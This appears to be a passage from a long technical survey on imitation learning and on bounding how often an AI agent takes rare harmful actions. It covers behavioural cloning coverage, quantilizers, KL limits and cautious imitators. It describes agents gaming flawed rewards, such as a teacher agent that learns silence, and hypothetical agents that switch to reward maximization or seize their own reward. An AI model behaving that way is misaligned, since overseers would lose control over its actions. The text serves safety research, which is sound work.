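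Coverage matters because reinforcement learning after imitation can usually reward only what the imitator sometimes does. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), for instance, a model that produced a target sentence 42.8% of the time quickly learned to produce it more often, while models that never produced it failed to learn it.

Cloning does well by the usual standard, the expected loss of reward relative to the demonstrator. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proved that this loss is at most about H²S log T/T for an imitator that copies observed frequencies, where H is the number of steps in the task, S the number of situations and T the number of demonstrations. It also proved that no method that uses only demonstrations can do much better in the worst case. An imitator can miss rare actions and still do well by this standard,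 because an action that T demonstrations are likely to miss has a probability of around 1/T or less. In a one-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, losing such an action reduces the average reward by no more than that probability.

Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a counterexample with one decision, three actions and two possible environments. Suppose, for illustration, that the demonstrator takes the first action 98% of the time and the other two 1% each. In one environment only the second action earns a point, and in the other only the third does. Ten demonstrations contain neither rare action 82% of the time, and the clone then always takes the first action, which earns nothing in either environment.

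The clone earns 0, only 0.01 less than the demonstrator, while a policy that knew the environment would earn 1. However many trials the clone runs, they can't reveal which environment it is in, because it earns 0 in both. Any method that learns only from those trials has to guess, so in at least one of the two environments it will earn at least 0.5 less than the best policy on average.

The example is artificial because the demonstrator's rarest actions are its best ones. But something similar could be true of a careful stop, which is rare but may be very valuable in the one case where it prevents a disaster.

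### Restoring actions where the data are thin

A simple remedy is to have the clone act at random some of the time, but this adds noise even where the data show exactly what to do. In a task with 100 steps and two actions, where a single wrong action loses the whole reward, a clone that picks at random 1% of the time succeeds in only 61% of runs. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that for the noisy policy to keep cloning's reward guarantee, the γ it can ensure in some tasks must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T as the number of demonstrations, T, grows.

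Their own method, posterior behavioural cloning (PostBC), adds randomness according to how uncertain the data leave the demonstrator's behaviour. It starts from the assumption that every policy the demonstrator might have is equally likely, updates on the data, and averages over the policies that remain plausible. With A possible actions, the resulting probability for an action is

(number of times it appears + 1) / (n + A).

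Suppose that 100 demonstrations of the blocked update contain 98 routine actions, two stops, no shortcuts and no deletions. The formula gives these actions probabilities of 95.2%, 2.9%, 1.0% and 1.0%. With 10,000 demonstrations, adding one to each count would hardly change the probabilities, so the policy approaches the clone wherever data are plentiful.

The guarantee applies to a policy that mixes the clone with a small share of the posterior policy. The posterior's weight is the smallest of 1/A, 1/H and 1/log(HT). In a 100-step task with four actions, an action missing from the data therefore gets about a hundredth of the probability that the posterior gives it. The mixture keeps cloning's reward guarantee up to a constant factor and has a γ of roughly 1/(A + H) for rare actions. Wagenmaker and colleagues also show that no method with the same reward guarantee can ensure a γ much above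 1/A.

The factor of 1/A might be useful for a robot arm that chooses between a few movements. For a language model with 50,000 tokens to choose from, it would guarantee a probability of only 0.00004% for a refusal token that the demonstrator produces 2% of the time. The paper leaves open whether the method helps language models in practice.

#### What happened on robots

Robot actions are continuous, so they can't be counted the way discrete actions can. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train an ensemble of predictors, each on a random resample of the demonstrations (100 predictors worked best in one test). Where the predictors disagree, the data leave the right action uncertain. The researchers then add noise to the demonstrated actions in proportion to that disagreement, and train a policy to imitate the noisy actions.

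They compared policies before and after a simple improvement step. In this step, the robot makes practice runs, and a second network learns from the successes and failures to rate actions. The robot then samples several actions at each moment and takes the highest-rated one.

| Success rate | Cloning | Cloning with uniform noise | PostBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 simulated kitchen tasks, before | 22.2% | 20.9% | 23.5% |
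| The same, after 2,000 practice runs | 36.3% | 47.6% | 63.4% |
| Real robot, corn into pot, before | 3 of 20 | not tested | 7 of 20 |
| The same, after 100 practice runs | 5 of 20 | not tested | 13 of 20 |
| Real robot, pick up banana, before | 2 of 20 | not tested | 4 of 20 |
| The same, after 100 practice runs | 10 of 20 | not tested | 16 of 20 |

The theory predicts the largest benefit when there are few demonstrations, and the real robot learned from only ten. But each result comes from 20 trials, so a difference such as 3 versus 7 could easily be due to chance. On three simpler simulated tasks, the gains after 2,000 practice runs were smaller, from 2 to 13 percentage points.

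A further test suggests that the method works because it gives the rating network more actions to choose from. On a lifting task, the network did just as well when it learned from the ordinary clone's practice runs, provided that the PostBC policy supplied the actions (83% success, against 68% when the clone supplied them). None of these experiments measured how often the robots took a particular rare action, so they support the claim about coverage only indirectly.

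The claim that PostBC does not reduce ordinary performance has not held on every task. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, compared it with cloning on other simulated tasks. PostBC was more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but on some tasks its success rate on a single attempt was lower. They suspect that a perturbed action may no longer fit the unperturbed image paired with it, and they got better results by generating new images and actions together. *TMRL* (2026) reports a training method with better coverage than PostBC, but it measures coverage by success on unseen tasks, which does not directly compare q with p.

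### Training for longer can lose what the data contain

A rare behaviour may not last through training even if it is in the data. Sun and colleagues tracked robot policies during behavioural cloning using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts from the same starting position succeeds. Average success on one attempt tended to keep rising or level off late in training, while pass@k for large k peaked earlier and then fell.

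Further training can raise a policy's average success rate while lowering its chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts. Suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time from an easy starting position and 20% from a hard one, and further training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Averaged across the two positions, the success rate rises from 40% to 47.5%, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls from 95% to 50%. Sun and colleagues saw this kind of polarization, in which policies lost low-probability successes from the harder positions.

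Researchers trace the loss of rare actions to overfitting. When two policies were trained on separate sets of 200 demonstrations, their responses to new observations at first became more alike, then diverged as each policy fitted its own set more closely. On a real robot pushing a T-shaped block, with 680 training demonstrations, the policy from epoch 46 beat the one from epoch 200 by 10 percentage points on single attempts and by 20 on the best of five. A developer who keeps the last checkpoint, or the one with the best average, may keep the one that has lost more rare actions than any other.

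### The coverage principle

*The Coverage Principle* defines coverage more loosely, applying it to whole responses and allowing some to be missing. Its coverage profile at N is the share of the demonstrator's responses that the imitator produces at most 1/N as often as the demonstrator does (p/q ≥ N). A lower value means better coverage. The two definitions compare as follows in the coding example, with each action treated as a response.

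| Imitator | γ | Coverage profile at N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all rates | 1 | 0 |
| Cuts the stop from 2% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 2% |
| Drops the stop | 0 | 2% |
| Always takes the routine action | 0 | 3% |
| Takes the shortcut 5% of the time | 0.96 | 0 |
| Deletes the database 1% of the time | 0.99 | 0 |

The main theoretical claim is that next-token training needs less data to reach a good coverage profile than to reach a low forward KL. If the model assigns zero probability to a response the demonstrator sometimes gives, forward KL becomes infinite, but the coverage profile increases by at most the demonstrator's probability of giving that response.

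The best-fitting model gives zero probability to a rare outcome that does not occur in its n examples. Such an outcome has a probability of at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, so the profile stays small. With 100 demonstrations this limit is 3%, which is the total probability of everything the coding demonstrator does apart from the routine action.

The other reason is that KL adds up over the tokens of a text, while the bound that *The Coverage Principle* proves for the profile has no explicit dependence on length. The proof uses the logarithmic loss, where each training response that a model underweights by a factor of N adds log N to the model's loss relative to that of the true distribution. A model with many such responses would fit the data worse than the true distribution does, so training would not select it. One part of the bound shrinks as N grows, and the other accounts for responses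 that the data do not contain.

In experiments on finding paths through graphs, the final KL grew in proportion to answer length, but the coverage profile did not. KL sometimes kept falling during training while coverage got worse, and coverage better predicted success within a large number of attempts.

#### Changing training to improve coverage

*The Coverage Principle* proposes four changes. The first is to rescale the updates in gradient descent. Plain gradient descent can have poor coverage on long texts because some prompts produce much larger updates than others, and rescaling removes the dependence on length. The second, for distillation, is to ignore the rest of a response in training once the accumulated KL between teacher and student passes log N. The third is to update the model slightly after each token it generates and reset it at the end of the response. The proofs for these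 three cover only a simplified model with fixed features. The fourth, a tournament between checkpoints, applies more widely. It selects the checkpoint that no rival beats by a factor of N on many held-out responses.

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a fine-tuning method and tested it on OLMo-3 7B, an open language model. At each step the method skips the examples whose loss has fallen most since the start, so it concentrates on those the model still fits badly. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, by up to 17 percentage points. Accuracy on a single attempt sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The rare behaviour in these tests was a correct solution to a mathematics or programming problem, so the results do not show whether the method would preserve refusals.

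#### How this fits with the negative result

One paper proves that cloning achieves good coverage and the other that it can fail to, but they use different measures. In the three-action example, a clone that lacks both rare actions has a coverage profile of 2% and a γ of zero. The missing 2% counts as a small error under the profile, whereas losing any action counts as total failure under γ. Wagenmaker and colleagues regard the two papers as complementary. They note that cloning falls short mainly when data are scarce, and that rescaling the updates would not help in their setting because it cannot supply an action missing from the data.

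For a careful stop, γ is the more relevant of the two. An imitator may have an excellent coverage profile or average loss and still have lost every stop.

Both measures can also mislead when applied to language models. The coverage profile compares the probabilities of exact texts, so an imitator that refuses as often as its demonstrator but in different words would appear to have lost the refusals. *The Coverage Principle* lists coverage based on meaning as future work. A γ for individual tokens can instead hide a loss, because the shortfalls multiply. An imitator with a γ of 0.5 at every token could produce a particular ten-token refusal about a thousand times less often than its demonstrator.

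### What language models do with the tail

In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) made an early measurement of how language models treat rare text. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could compute the probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences of that language and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones for 500,000 other sentences.

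The new models underestimated the probability of the language's sentences, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. Some underestimation was unavoidable, because the average of log(q/p) over a demonstrator's own text is minus the forward KL, so it is negative for any imperfect imitator. The definition does not determine where the lost probability goes. The models overestimated sentences that the researchers had garbled by swapping, deleting, inserting and substituting tokens, rather than common sentences. In the coding example, this means that probability moved from the stop to actions that the demonstrator never takes.

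More data reduced the errors, but they had levelled off by 30 million sentences. The models were small by current standards, and an artificial language may lack some of the structure of a real one.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, ran a related test on models of up to about 70 billion parameters. They compared the entropy of the text a model writes with its loss on human text. The two should match, but the models' text became more random as it got longer. Their explanation starts with tokens that appeared only once in a model's training data. If the model produces one, the context becomes unfamiliar, and the text that follows may go wrong.

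How fast this improves depends on how heavy the tail is. In their simplified theory, the chance of producing a once-seen token falls as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of data and α measures how steeply frequencies drop from common items to rare ones. Code has an α of about 1.5, so cutting the chance tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data. Ordinary text has an α close to 1, so the chance barely falls, because more data keep adding new rare items. The measurements roughly matched the theory, with larger models clearly better calibrated on code but only slightly better on text.

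This matters mostly in rare situations, such as the many kinds of dangerous request. Cao and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowers entropy, and that the largest models end up with too little. A model that starts with too much odd behaviour can therefore have too little variety after later training.

How well a model learns something rare can depend on its other training data as well as on the number of examples. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested small models on rare words and found that those trained on 100 million words handled them better than those trained on 10 million, even for words that appeared equally often in both datasets. The additional text seems to help a model learn more from each example. A few refusals might likewise have more effect on a model already trained on a lot of text about what makes a request dangerous, though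 the study did not test that.

### Coverage keeps the shortcut too

Neither definition of coverage distinguishes a careful stop from an unsafe shortcut, and neither do the four divergences. If γ is 0.5, the imitator must stop at least 1% of the time and take the shortcut at least 0.5% of the time. If a developer used PostBC to protect the stop, the same formula would restore a missing shortcut. The database deletion, which the demonstrator never chose, would get the same probability as the missing shortcut, because the method does not distinguish actions the demonstrator avoids from those the log happened to miss. A developer who knows that deletion is out of the question could exclude it in the starting assumptions.

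Coverage also does little to stop harmful actions from becoming more frequent. An imitator with parameter γ can raise an action's probability from p to as much as 1 − γ(1 − p). The shortcut's probability could rise from 1% to 50.5% with a γ of 0.5, and to about 5% even with a γ of 0.96.

In the robot experiments, a wider range of actions was useful because a second network rated them and discarded the bad ones. A coding agent that just samples its next action has no such filter, so it will take a restored shortcut in proportion to the shortcut's probability. Keeping that probability low requires a separate upper limit on q/p.

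## What guarantees that rare harmful actions stay rare

The amplification factor, c, is the largest value of q/p over all actions. An imitator with a factor of 2 takes no action more than twice as often as its demonstrator does. Suppose the limit also holds for whole courses of action, each covering everything an agent does from the start of a session to the end. The chance of a harm is the sum, over all courses of action, of the chance that the agent follows the course times the chance that the course leads to the harm. Replacing the demonstrator with the imitator multiplies each term by at most c, so the chance of the harm also rises at most c-fold. The argument works for any harm, including ones nobody has thought of, provided that actions have the same effects whoever takes them.

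A limit on each single step is much weaker, because the factors multiply. If an imitator is 1.1 times as likely as its demonstrator to take each of 100 steps, it could follow the whole course of action nearly 14,000 times as often. To keep the overall factor below 2, the factor at each step would have to stay below 1.007.

In the coding example, the imitator that deletes the database 1% of the time has an infinite amplification factor, even though it is the closest to the demonstrator on three of the four divergences. The imitator that takes the shortcut 5% of the time has a factor of 5. The imitator that always takes the routine action has a factor of only 1.03, so an upper limit on q/p does almost nothing to preserve the demonstrator's 2% of stops.

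The guarantee does protect refusals that are nearly certain, even in rare situations, because limiting how often the imitator complies also preserves its refusals. Suppose a demonstrator refuses 99% of dangerous requests and complies with 1%. An imitator that is at most twice as likely as the demonstrator to take any action complies with at most 2%, so it refuses at least 98%.

### Sampling from the best tenth

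A developer often wants an agent to do better than its demonstrator, which means taking some actions more often than the demonstrator does. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to make actions more frequent by a known factor. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the resulting agent, a quantilizer, as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximizes a score.

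A quantilizer ranks the available actions by a score, such as expected usefulness. It goes down the ranking until the demonstrator's probabilities for the actions add up to some share t, and then picks among those actions in the demonstrator's proportions. Because their probabilities add up to t, making them add up to 1 means dividing each by t. Each chosen action therefore has q = p/t, an action that straddles the cut-off has less, and the rest have zero. So q is never more than p/t, and for any cost that is never negative,

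Σ q × cost ≤ (1/t) × Σ p × cost.

A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth has an expected cost at most ten times the demonstrator's. In the coding example, its rates depend on the ranking, shown here from best to worst, with all rates in per cent:

| Ranking | Routine action | Stop | Shortcut | Deletes the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator, for comparison | 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shortcut, routine, stop | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
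| Shortcut, stop, routine | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Stop, routine, shortcut | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine, then either | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut can rise from 1% to at most 10%, and the deletion stays at zero even if the score ranks it above everything else. But a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% could take the shortcut every time. The method does not protect against a harm that is as common as the share of actions it samples from.

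Drawing N actions from the demonstrator and keeping the one with the best score gives a similar limit. An action can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, so an action with probability p is chosen with probability at most Np, an increase of at most a factor of N. With ten draws, the shortcut is chosen at most 9.6% of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) examines this method in language models, where it is vulnerable because the score may be accurate only for typical answers. The paper keeps the sampling unchanged but subtracts a penalty from the score, which is small for typical answers and large for atypical ones.

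Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and the coding example shows how they could. If harm requires five shortcuts in a row, the demonstrator causes it once in every 10 billion five-decision runs. An agent that samples from the top tenth at each step could cause it once in every 100,000 runs, which is 100,000 times as often. Ranking whole runs and sampling from the top tenth of those would limit the increase in frequency to a factor of 10, but the agent would have to compare complete runs before acting.

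### Why a worst-case argument leads to quantilizers

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on costs gets a higher score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the argument as a game. The agent chooses how likely it is to take each action, and an adversary then chooses hidden costs, which the score leaves out. The agent knows only that the demonstrator's average hidden cost is at most k.

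The adversary does best by putting all the cost on the action with the highest q/p, where q and p are the probabilities that the agent and the demonstrator take it. That action's cost can be as high as k/p, which makes the agent's average cost q × k/p = ck. The worst-case hidden cost is therefore k times the amplification factor c. If the agent ever does something the demonstrator never does, the worst-case hidden cost has no limit.

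With a limit of c, the agent can assign each action a probability of at most cp. It scores highest by assigning that maximum to the best action, then to the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a quantilizer with t = 1/c.

For example, suppose a shortcut scores 10 points, the routine action 5 and a stop 0, and the demonstrator's average hidden cost is at most 0.1. Plain imitation scores 4.95 on average and guarantees 4.85 after the hidden cost. Sampling from the top half guarantees 4.9, from the top tenth 4.5, and from the top 1% nothing. The best guarantee, about 4.95, comes from t = 0.98, where the agent copies the demonstrator except that it never stops.

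This is a bad result for anyone who values the stops, and it follows from assuming that a score leaves out only harms. A careful stop may also have a large benefit that the score omits. Carey extended the theory to include hidden benefits as well as hidden harms, and found that if neither has a limit, only exact imitation guarantees anything. If harms have a limit but benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing, never from a quantilizer in between.

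The argument fails when actions can also have hidden benefits, because these can cancel hidden costs in the demonstrator's average. Suppose every routine action has a hidden cost of 1, from errors that build up unnoticed, and every stop has a hidden benefit of 48.5, from catching those errors. The demonstrator's average hidden effect is zero. An agent that drops the stops loses about 1 point per decision, and if both numbers were a million times larger, it would lose about a million. Taylor had noted a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

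Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In pinball, a player can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick the true objective penalizes. The quantilizers were trained to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest flawed scores. On all three tasks they beat reinforcement learning agents, which got high flawed scores but did badly on the true objective.

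The quantilizers did less well against ordinary cloning. On the hopping task, cloning the top 1% of the demonstrations worked much better than cloning all of them, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than ordinary cloning. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey points out that the guarantee holds for the demonstrator's exact probabilities, whereas these agents learned an approximation from samples. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a design engineers could build.

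### What total variation and reverse KL allow

Instead of capping q/p, a developer can train an agent to maximize a reward while limiting its divergence from a trusted policy. How well this protects against rare harms depends on the divergence. The table compares three changes that each raise an event's probability by about five percentage points.

| Change in the event's probability | Total variation | Reverse KL (nats) | Amplification factor |
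|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 6% | 0.05 | 0.059 | 6 |
| From one in a million to 5% | 0.05 | 0.49 | 50,000 |
| From never to 5% | 0.05 | infinite | infinite |

Total variation is the same for all three changes. Reverse KL penalizes the second about eight times as much as the first and rules out the third. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that if an agent maximizes reward under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely than they were under the trusted policy. Total variation counts moved probability the same wherever it goes, so the agent moves it all to the highest-scoring action, however strange that action is. This happens even when the developer knows the trusted policy exactly.

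A limit on reverse KL still allows a lot of amplification, because the penalty for making an event more likely grows only with the logarithm of the event's rarity. A limit of 0.49 nats allows a one-in-a-million event to reach 5% and a one-in-a-trillion event to reach about 2%. A limit of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the trusted policy does once in 22,000 sessions, since log(22,000) is about 10.

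### Asking the demonstrator when plausible models disagree

Quantilizers and divergence limits both start from the demonstrator's probabilities, which a developer usually has to estimate. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that stays cautious about what it doesn't know. Earlier theory assumed the learner could start again after a mistake, like a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash. Their setting has no restarts, the environment and the demonstrator can both be random, and the imitator learns while it acts.

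The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a weight for each. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator raises the weights of the models that gave that action a high probability. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose instead.

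Suppose three models of the coding demonstrator remain, and model A is the true one. Rates are in per cent.

| | Routine action | Stop | Shortcut | Deletes the database | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Model B | 94 | 5 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Model C | 96 | 1 | 0 | 3 | – |
| Average of the three | 95.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum of the three | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

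An imitator that averaged the models would delete the database 1% of the time, because one of them predicts deletions. The cautious imitator never deletes it, because it takes each action with the lowest probability that any model on the list assigns to it. As long as the true model is on the list, that lowest probability can't exceed the true model's, so the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take any action.

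Adding the demonstrator's answers brings the total probability to 0.05% for the shortcut and 98.85% for the routine action, the latter slightly above the demonstrator's own 97%. In general, the amplification factor for one step can be as high as 1 plus the chance of asking. These small excesses multiply over a long run, so a guarantee for whole runs requires a limit on how often the imitator asks.

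If later evidence rules out model C, the minimums become 94%, 2% and 1%, and the imitator asks 3% of the time. It now takes the shortcut itself as often as the demonstrator does. The method protects against actions the demonstrator might never take, but it still learns the demonstrator's actual bad habits.

#### A toy run

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the demonstrator answers yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² (about half a million) possible demonstrators. A client leaves for good once the recommendations clearly fail to match the client's tastes.

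Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, or on 1.5% of steps, and no client ever left. Only about three in eight steps call for a recommendation, so it asked on about 4% of those. In one run, the best-supported model at step 1,000 gave one recommendation a probability of 22%. The other models still under consideration gave it between 11% and 44%, and the imitator used the lowest of these, 11%.

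#### The guarantee and its price

The main theorem, on preserving unlikeliness, states that an event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator. It applies to any event within a fixed number of steps, however bad the event is. Earlier guarantees usually assumed a bounded loss, which treats a rise from 1% to 2% the same as a rise from one in a billion to just over 1%. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda argue that the second rise should worry people far more, because the risk people accept depends partly on how bad the outcome is, and they keep the worst outcomes very rare.

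The bound shrinks very slowly as events become rarer. For extremely rare events, it is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of log(1/p), where p is the probability that the demonstrator causes the event, so squaring p makes the bound only about eight times smaller. The constants are also large. With four actions, 100 steps, an initial weight of 10% on the true model and α = 0.01, the bound drops below 100% only when p is below about 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰. The theorem shows that such a guarantee is possible without restarts, but it would not support a numerical safety claim about a coding agent.

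A related theorem limits the sum, over all future steps, of the cube of the chance of asking. The sum is finite, so asking becomes rarer, though it may never stop. The guarantees also depend on several conditions:

- The true demonstrator must be on the initial list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say that this is often unrealistic.
- The true model must survive the cut. The chance that it ever drops out is at most α divided by its initial weight, so choosing α requires an estimate of that weight.
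- The environment and the demonstrator must respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.
- The demonstrator must be available to answer.

### Why staying close to a learned imitator may not be enough

Reinforcement learning on language models often penalises reverse KL divergence from a base model, which is itself an imitator of human text. The developer wants the agent to stay close to human behaviour and uses the base model as a stand-in for it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that this can fail. One reason is that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other.

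In the coding example, suppose the base model is the imitator that deletes the database 1% of the time, which has a forward KL of only 0.010 nats. An agent identical to the base model has a reverse KL of zero from the base model and an infinite reverse KL from the demonstrator. If deletion increases the reward, the agent can raise the probability of deletion from 1% to 5% with a reverse KL of only 0.041 nats from the base model. If the base model had given deletion a probability of one in a million, reaching 5% would have required 0.49 nats.

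#### Situations that have never come up

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that training the base model on more data hardly helps in new situations, even if the model is an ideal imitator. Their ideal imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable explanation of the data and halves an explanation's initial weight for each extra bit in its program.

Suppose all the demonstrations date from before 2027. One explanation is that the demonstrator will go on behaving as before. Another is that the demonstrator will behave as before until 2027 and then do whatever maximizes the reward. The two predict the existing data equally well, so no amount of that data can change their relative weights. If the added clause takes 20 bits, the strange explanation keeps about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. (A real clause would probably be longer, since it has to specify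 the event, the reward and a search for policies that earn a lot of it.)

An agent that switches to maximizing reward in 2027 therefore incurs a penalty of about 14 nats. The penalty applies only once, because as soon as the agent starts to behave strangely, the imitator shifts its weight to the explanation that the agent has switched, and predicts the rest. The penalty is the same whether the agent then acts for an hour or for ten years, and it doesn't depend on whether any demonstrator would ever behave like that.

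More experience uses up the simple kinds of new event, so the agent needs a longer description of the event it is waiting for. But the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues compare this to the way self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions.

No one can run Solomonoff induction, and real language models only roughly resemble it. The argument also assumes that very high reward is a sign of bad behaviour, which would be true if the agent could get the most reward by taking control of its own reward. The switch would be less risky for a developer whose reward is accurate.

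#### A teacher that stops talking

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B was the base model and also generated the student's replies. The agent earned a reward when a second model rated those replies as positive in tone. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, over which the agent had a total reverse KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

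The agent with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The agent with 10 nats used nearly all its budget moving towards the same pattern and partly succeeded.

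GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%. The researchers doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 of the real conversations collected for training. If they are right, the 10-nat agent diverged from real teachers by more than the 10 nats it was allowed to diverge from the base model, which imitates them.

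When the total divergence budget was the same, the agents were silent for at least as large a share of the time in longer conversations as in shorter ones, even though their average divergence per token was lower. The researchers conclude that developers should monitor total divergence.

The experiment supports part of the theory. An agent used a small budget to push an imitator into a simple pattern, which the imitator then continued. The theory also needs policies with very high reward to be generally simple, and the experiment doesn't show that. The failure it does show, silence, is annoying but not dangerous. The sample was also small. The researchers trained three agents on the larger budget and four on the smaller, and they discarded one of those four because it had not learned to earn enough reward.

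#### Using the cautious imitator as the base

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose replacing the base model with the cautious 2022 imitator, a change they sum up as going from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator still considers, the imitator assigns each action at most the probability the demonstrator does. An agent's reverse KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its reverse KL from the demonstrator, so any limit on the first also holds for the second. If the demonstrator never deletes databases, an agent kept within any finite limit never does either.

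The researchers had no practical version to test. A small set of trained models might stand in for the list of plausible demonstrators, but the researchers hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the set covers every relevant possibility. For example, five models trained on the same log could all make the same mistake about what the demonstrator does in 2027.

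*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) applies a related rule to existing models without treating them as guesses about one demonstrator. The rule picks one of k models at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that answer, divided by the average over all k. After R rejections, it abstains. On each try, the chance of producing a particular answer is at most that answer's average probability under any s of the models, including the s safest, so the chance over R tries is at most R times that average. The developer needs to know that at least s of the models are safe, but not which ones.

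With s = 1, the rule uses the lowest probability any model gives, as the 2022 imitator does. For the three models in the coding table, it would accept 95% of draws and never delete the database. For long texts it could abstain far more often, because two safe models may word the same refusal differently and give each other's exact wording a tiny probability.

### Caution and posterior widening do opposite things with doubt

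Posterior behavioural cloning, which widens the choice of actions where data are thin, averages over the policies a demonstrator might have. The cautious imitator instead gives each action its lowest probability under any plausible policy. From the log of 98 routine actions and two stops, averaging gives the shortcut and the deletion about 1% each, while the cautious imitator gives both zero. If the plausible policies covered the usual 95% range for each action's rate, the cautious imitator would take the routine action 93% of the time, stop 0.2% of the time and ask the remaining 7% or so.

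Which of these is better depends on how much harm a mistake does and what happens next. A robot that drops a banana can try again and learn from the failure, so it benefits from a wider choice of actions. For a coding agent with access to a live database, trying the deletion even once may do too much harm, and answering a question takes the owner perhaps a minute.

Widening also makes later reinforcement learning riskier if the reward is flawed. The reverse KL penalty for always taking an action is 4.6 nats if the starting policy takes it 1% of the time, and 13.8 nats if the starting policy takes it one time in a million. The extra probability that helps training find useful actions missing from the log also makes harmful ones equally easy to amplify.

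Caution also makes careful behaviour rarer. In the three-model example, the imitator stops on its own only 1% of the time, half the demonstrator's rate. Asking makes up for this if the person who answers is as careful as the original demonstrator and reads the question properly. But an owner who gets hundreds of questions a day may start approving everything, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

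### Does the limit rule out useful actions?

An agent limited to what its demonstrator might do can't use a solution that no demonstrator would find. A quantilizer can reach an answer that the demonstrator would give once in a billion tries, but making that answer likely means allowing other actions to become up to a billion times as likely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues accept that their approach could limit superhuman systems. They describe it as a way to get decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, and offer no way to reach the best possible performance.

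Part of the loss is avoidable, because an agent can do something new through a series of ordinary steps. A programmer, for example, can write an original program using only familiar edits. But the limit on harm depends on the amplification factor for the whole series, and 30 steps with a factor of 2 each also multiply to about a billion. The guarantee limits brilliant and disastrous sequences of ordinary steps in the same way.

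Good results are often easier to recognize than good actions. A developer can reward an agent for a correct proof or a program that passes its tests without knowing how a person would have produced it. If the output is easy to check and does nothing until someone uses it, keeping the agent close to human behaviour gives up a lot of performance for little extra safety. Taylor suggested something similar, a restricted domain in which the quantilizer has a low impact without needing a low impact everywhere.

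The objection is much weaker for actions like the shortcut. An agent could be better than any person at finding the fault in a script and still switch off permission checks no more often than a careful person does. A developer could cap q/p only for certain kinds of action, such as changing permissions, deleting data or sending money, and leave the search for solutions uncapped. But someone would have to list those actions in advance, and the cap would no longer cover harms nobody had thought of.

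## What robots and driving systems do with uncommon demonstrations

Steering angles, speeds and joint positions are continuous, so a robot can lose a demonstrated action by blending it with another as well as by dropping it. A car, for example, can do something halfway between stopping and carrying on, which a coding agent cannot.

### When the average of two safe actions is dangerous

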